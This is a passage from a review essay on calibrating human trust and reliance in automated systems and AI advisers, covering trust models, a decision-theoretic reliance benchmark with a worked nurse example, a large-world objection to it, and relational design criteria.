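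Designers can also directly set some influences on trust. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites a study in which a robot swarm's formation affected people's trust when they could not readily tell how well the swarm was doing its task. An engineer can easily change the formation, but if it doesn't affect performance, the change affects trust without affecting trustworthiness, much like the sentence about the top-50 law firm.

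### Which assurance affects which part of trust?

Israelsen and Ahmed admit that nobody yet knows how to link a machine's capabilities precisely to the parts of trust that its assurances target. They ask, for instance, whether anyone has developed a satisfactory assurance that draws on a machine's learning and targets situational normality. They also leave open whether researchers can show that a specific assurance causes a specific behaviour.

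The robot that apologised with a sad face regained trust mostly in its communication and less in its competence. A designer who saw only overall trust might wrongly conclude that the apology had settled people's doubts about the robot's work.

Such experiments are scarce but feasible. Seven classes of assurance and three parts of trust make 21 effects to measure. One questionnaire can cover all three parts, so a single experiment would need seven groups and a control group. With 100 people in each group, or 800 in total, it would usually detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is about twice as many people as in Bo and colleagues' experiment on language-model advice. The results would still apply to only one machine and one example of each class. An explanation might fail because it was badly written, even if a better one would work.

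### One task and an average person

Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot uses the same coefficients for everyone, but an average can be wrong about most of the people it came from. Suppose half of all drivers switch off a car's automation when their trust falls below 0.3, and the other half when it falls below 0.7. A model that uses the average threshold of 0.5 predicts that every driver with a trust of 0.6 will leave the automation on, which is wrong for half of them.

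OPTIMo and the driving models avoid this by fitting each person separately, but they need minutes of use and repeated ratings before they work. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) instead predicts how a person's trust will change from their characteristics. If the predictions are good enough, a machine could start with numbers from similar people and correct them during use.

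Applying a trust model to a new task is harder. Yu and colleagues could reuse the table-clearing robot's method for driving, but the coefficients for bottles and wine glasses don't apply at a road junction. Each new task requires new data, often from a questionnaire after every few actions. The delivery truck's confidence report was easier to adapt to other machines, probably because it contains no model of the person.

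### Trust or reliance as the target

A designer who can't measure trust well might aim at reliance instead. Israelsen and Ahmed support this approach by citing *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In its three studies, Cameron University students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of Fort Sill terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

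According to Israelsen and Ahmed, feedback about the aid's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, without a matching change in their reliance. In the same research program, Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation of why the aid might err increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. These findings support measuring behaviour, but they also show that more reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

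Other experiments have also had mixed results. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues, people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it more and relied on it more than people who did not.

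Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence offers one explanation for the mixed results. On the S-shaped curve that Gao and Lee fitted, an increase of 0.2 in trust raises the probability of automatic control from about 49% to 72% if trust starts 0.1 below self-confidence, but only from about 3% to 7% if it starts 0.8 below. Feedback could therefore change many people's trust ratings without changing what most of them choose. However, *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* (2019) found no support for the idea that misuse and disuse come from comparing trust with self-confidence. It suggests instead that people divide the work badly because they see themselves and the system as a team in which nobody has assigned responsibility.

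Reliance is the better target when designers can observe it and know which decisions were right. Trust ratings then help with diagnosis, such as finding out whether an operator rejects good advice because they doubt the machine or because they are too busy to read it. Designers of a guide robot for fires can't observe how people rely on it in a real fire until one happens, so they may have to work with ratings and drills despite their faults.

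### A benchmark from decision theory

Designers who aim for appropriate reliance need to know how much reliance is appropriate. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. (This is Ziyang Guo, not the Guo of the Beta-distribution model.) In some studies, people helped by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in the same studies, most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like relying on it too much.

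One definition of appropriate reliance uses cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The person's level of reliance is the probability that they choose the AI's answer in those cases. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible in the case, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff.

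In an invented example, a nurse and an AI disagree about 100 skin photographs, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 clear photographs. On the 40 blurred ones, the AI is right 30% of the time and the nurse 70%. The nurse follows the AI on 40 clear photographs and 10 blurred ones.

| Way of deciding | Right on clear photographs | Right on blurred photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
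| Always keep the nurse's answer | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Always follow the AI | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Ideal choice | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| Ideal choice, but following the AI only 50 times | 46 | 28 | 74 |
| What the nurse did | 38 | 24 | 62 |

The baseline is the score of the better of the two simple policies, here 66 correct answers. The benchmark is 82, so the nurse could gain at most 16 correct answers by combining the two sources. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI 60 times and the nurse follows it 50 times, so the nurse underrelies on it.

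Guo and colleagues split the nurse's shortfall of 20 answers into reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss is the 8 answers (82 − 74) the nurse lost by following the AI too rarely. Discrimination loss is the other 12 (74 − 62), lost by following it on the wrong photographs. They divide each by the possible gain of 16, giving 0.50 and 0.75.

A designer would respond to these losses differently. Reliance loss may come from misjudging the AI's accuracy, which telling the nurse how accurate it was on past cases might correct. To reduce discrimination loss, the designer would need to help the nurse tell one photograph from another, for example by warning when an image is blurred. The usual definition does not separate the two losses. It also counts unavoidable errors against the nurse, since even the ideal decision-maker would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 12 right ones in this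 example.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretations had left out. The benchmark would also suit the armour adviser because it takes payoffs into account. Even a person with perfectly calibrated trust should reject the adviser's light-armour advice, which comparing trust with reliability doesn't show.

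### When nobody knows the right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reply that the method works only when the decision problem is already settled. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes the path, which has no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The advice was accurate and the hiker followed it, but we cannot judge from this whether the hiker decided well. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better, and the AI suggested none of these.

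The argument rests on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options and possible outcomes, and they know the probabilities or could in principle learn them. In a large world, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown and may be unknowable. Guo and colleagues' approach builds in a general way on the work of the decision theorist Leonard Savage. According to Benk and Sokol, Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility to large worlds. Benk and Sokol add that an AI can change a user's goals during the decision, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

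Benk and Sokol also point out that trusting an adviser is only one way to handle uncertainty. People follow rules, take small, reversible steps, or stick to a routine. An AI could help someone choose between these strategies or work out their goals and options. Most research on trust calibration tests only whether people accept a recommended choice.

Researchers built the table-clearing task, the armour missions and the deliveries as small worlds, so Guo and colleagues' benchmark fits them well. It fits much less well when a client asks an assistant whether to settle a lawsuit. Even then, some parts of the question have checkable answers, such as whether a cited case exists and whether the sums are right. A designer could measure reliance on those parts without claiming to score the whole decision.

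The objection also applies to engineered systems. The delivery truck's model, for example, may leave out potholes that the dispatcher wants to avoid, and the benchmark can't detect what is missing from the payoffs it starts with.

Benk and Sokol don't yet offer a replacement measure. They would judge a decision by whether its structure represented the person's goals and whether the strategy suited it. They concede that many people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Until someone turns that standard into a test, a designer can use it to question an experiment but not to compare two displays.

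### Could a model do without trust?

Several of the nine cases suggest that a system could do without an estimate of trust. The armour adviser's trust state is nearly the same as the participant's last answer. Adding trust barely improved the table-clearing robot's predictions of what people would do. Okamura and Yamada's warning worked without estimating trust, using only people's choices and the drone's reliability.

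Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton report a more extreme result, in which participants seemed indifferent to how the automation behaved and responded only to how often its alarm sounded. In a simple model of the process, this indifference results from a simple reward structure and the lack of an explicit penalty for trusting the automation. This supports predicting behaviour from rewards and alarm rates, at least in that task. But if trusting the automation carried no obvious penalty, participants were hardly vulnerable to it, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability. The experiment may show only that trust is unnecessary where little is at stake.

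Lee and See argue that trust helps people cope with automation too complex to understand fully. If so, trust should matter most with complicated machines and unfamiliar situations. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work by Sanders and others that fits this prediction. In that work, the relationship between trust and reliance grew stronger as combat systems became more complex and situations more novel. Simple laboratory tasks may therefore understate what a trust variable can add.

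A model that includes trust can also explain why a person acts, while one that predicts the action directly cannot. If a supervisor takes over from a drone, the cause may be distrust, growing confidence in their own steering or a new target. Showing the drone's record might help with distrust but would waste the supervisor's time if the target had changed. A model has to represent the other causes as well as trust to tell them apart, and most of the estimators leave out self-confidence.

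The idea that modelling trust helps predict reliance on new tasks is promising but untested. Software trained on when people take over from a drone along coastlines has no data about how they respond to a landing, but some of their trust in the drone may carry over to it. Soh and colleagues' model did predict people's trust on new household tasks, but it predicted trust ratings rather than reliance. A direct test, which none of the nine cases includes, would fit one model with a trust variable and one without it on the same task, then compare how well they predict what the same people do on a second task. For a single task with plenty of records, predicting reliance directly is simpler and probably better.

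### A relational alternative

In all nine cases, one person judges one machine, usually as its supervisor or the recipient of its advice. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, think this arrangement is too narrow for machines that work alongside people on loosely defined tasks. (This is Jessica Lee, not John Lee of the juice plant.) They describe most earlier research as informational, because it is about what the machine should display, how much and when. In their relational view, the smallest unit of study is the pair of person and machine, and trust develops from how the two respond to each other over time.

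The quality that Chiou and Lee want designers to build is responsivity, a machine's capacity to foresee what help will be useful and to give it as circumstances change, within a particular set of goals. A fast answer isn't responsive if it interrupts someone at a bad moment. They have five working criteria:

- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for the task, and gives timely notice if it doesn't.
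- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when they have missed a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
- **Contextualisation:** it keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with its partner's immediate goals.

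For the convoy vehicle, this would mean detecting that the supervisor had overlooked a sighting of the pursuer and pointing it out before the next junction, which a confidence score alone would not do.

Relational theory, like the older models, is hard to turn into system behaviour. Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that it needs more work before designers can use it, and they know of no existing instrument for measuring responsivity. Their team drew up criteria from a list of 15 known problems, then searched for relevant studies and found 2,981 titles, 315 of which they prioritised for full review. They found substantial support for each criterion but have not yet turned the criteria into a tested scoring guide. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also call relational theory conceptual, and note that a modeller would have to specify the goal environment, which varies widely.

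Some criteria are also harder to sense than trust. To anticipate a person's needs, a machine has to estimate what they have noticed, what they want and how they like to work, all of which are latent variables too. Prioritisation could also cause conflict, because a vehicle that follows the commander's goals over its supervisor's may be doing its job and still lose the supervisor's trust. The relational view does add the useful question of whether the pair copes better when something unexpected happens, but few of the nine cases measured that.

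### Were the 2018 claims right?

According to Israelsen and Ahmed, as of 2018 the fields that had studied trust explicitly had focused largely on psychological models and not on behaviours that designers could use. They also knew of no work that had enabled a machine to observe how users responded to its assurances and adapt, "at least not in the trust cycle setting".

The first claim describes the emphasis of the research fairly. The web-shop surveys, the plant equations and the factor lists all explain trust much better than they specify what to build. But there were exceptions in the fields the claim covers. McKnight and colleagues had tested actual seals in 2004, and Desai and colleagues had shown that confidence feedback changed how people divided the driving.

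The survey's second claim was slightly too strong when it was published, and it no longer holds. In 2016, Xu had already described the drone that slowed down after a loss of trust. Slowing down was an assurance in the survey's sense, and the drone used the supervisor's behaviour to decide when to stop. The table-clearing robot appeared in the same year as the survey. The armour controllers and the warnings by Okamura and Yamada followed by 2020.

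Experiments with closed-loop systems have not shown whether adapting to a person's trust is worth the effort. Researchers did not compare the drone, the table-clearing robot or the armour adviser with some simple rules that might have worked as well. Srinivasan and Thomason made the most useful comparison and found that explanations timed according to people's trust worked better than constant ones, but their assistant had to ask people to rate their trust after every question.
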